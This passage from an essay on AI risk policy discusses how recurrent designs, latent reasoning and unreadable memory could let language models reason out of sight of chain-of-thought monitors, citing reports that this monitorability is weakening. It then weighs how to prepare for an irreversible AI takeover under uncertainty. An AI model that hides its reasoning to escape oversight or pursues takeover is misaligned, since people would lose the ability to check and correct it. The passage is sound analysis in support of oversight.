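- **Recurrent networks** carry a running state from token to token, so the depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text.
- **Reasoning in numbers** feeds the output of the last layer back into the model without turning it into a token. Each unwritten thought can then add another pass through all the layers.
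- **A lasting memory that people cannot read** removes the bound altogether, because its contents could be the result of any amount of earlier computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason. Hybrids such as Kimi K3 might allow more hidden reasoning than ordinary transformers, but the actual depth could be well below the bound.

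*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that drafts a passage and revises it repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time. The model's opaque serial depth can be up to 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary model if people cannot interpret its intermediate steps, but is only about 1.1 times as large if they can.

The benefit is already shrinking. In late 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that models are increasingly able to reason without writing their reasoning down. In the institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

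People who disagree about how capable language models are can still agree that the models' reasoning should stay readable. Marcus (2026), who has long argued that language models have fundamental weaknesses, criticised OpenAI in *Red Alert* after The Information reported that the company was working on a technique that would make less of models' reasoning visible. Winter (2026) writes in *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to examine it. Removing a limit that keeps reasoning readable would make models more useful but harder to oversee, so developers have a reason to keep it.

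### Two ways to be wrong

Governments and funders have to act before they know whether a limit will protect them. They might prepare for a danger the limit would have prevented, or rely on a limit that does not hold.

The harm from needless preparation depends on the measure. Unnecessary research uses money and skilled people that could have gone towards reducing fraud or other present harms. Unnecessary regulation delays useful products, which is Tayyar Madabushi's concern. Baum discusses a much more extreme proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for a worldwide ban on new large language models, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Such a policy could raise the risk of war between nuclear powers.

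False alarms also damage credibility. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that if people name a year for transformative AI to arrive and that year passes without incident, others may dismiss everything they say about the danger.

Relying on a limit that doesn't exist could do far more harm, because people may not be able to correct the mistake. Baum expects a takeover to be irreversible, so any measures against it have to come beforehand.

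A calculation with illustrative numbers again shows how confident someone would need to be in the limit before research stopped being worthwhile. Suppose a research programme would achieve nothing if there is a limit, but would otherwise lower the chance of a $500 billion disaster by two percentage points. The disaster is about the size of the botnet attack that Amodei fears.

| Confidence in the limit | Expected saving from the research |
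|---|---|
| 50% | $5 billion |
| 90% | $1 billion |
| 99% | $100 million |

Even someone who is 90% sure of the limit should be willing to pay up to $1 billion for this programme. The same reasoning counts against very expensive measures. Suppose halting all AI development would cost $100 billion and remove a 10% chance of the disaster. At 90% confidence in the limit, the expected saving would be only $5 billion. The halt would be worth the cost only if the danger were much larger, as it would be if the outcome could be extinction.

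Baum similarly advises governments to adopt measures that bring benefits even if there is no danger of takeover, such as building strong institutions to oversee AI. They should also watch for warning signs and be ready to act much more forcefully if these appear, for instance by halting research until the danger has passed. Several of these signs have since appeared, so Baum's 2024 case against forceful measures needs to be reassessed.

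Waiting for warning signs works best for measures that take effect quickly. A government could order a halt to training within weeks if it already had the legal powers, but nobody can create a research field in that time. Work on severe risks has to begin before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them, a problem that Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

Ord makes the same point about timing. His 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI is 3 to 100 years, and he does not expect the uncertainty to clear up before it arrives. He warns officials against assuming whichever date suits them. He compares those who do to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

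A proven limit would probably push the date back, which Ord sees as a reason to start work that takes many years to produce results. Founding a research field, training students and doing foundational research produce little in three years but can achieve a great deal in fifteen. Forethought adds that delay can reduce what such work achieves, because the work builds on itself. Effective altruism, a movement that supports much of the research on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a community becomes 1.6 to 3 times as large in five years, so a field that starts five years late has a lot of growth to make up.

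More time also changes which research is worth doing. Ord is less enthusiastic about approaches that depend on the details of today's world if transformative AI is decades away, because the leading companies and the technology may have changed by then. A funder convinced that language models are limited would therefore have a good reason to move money from methods that work only on language models to general theory and researcher training, but not necessarily to delay alignment research.
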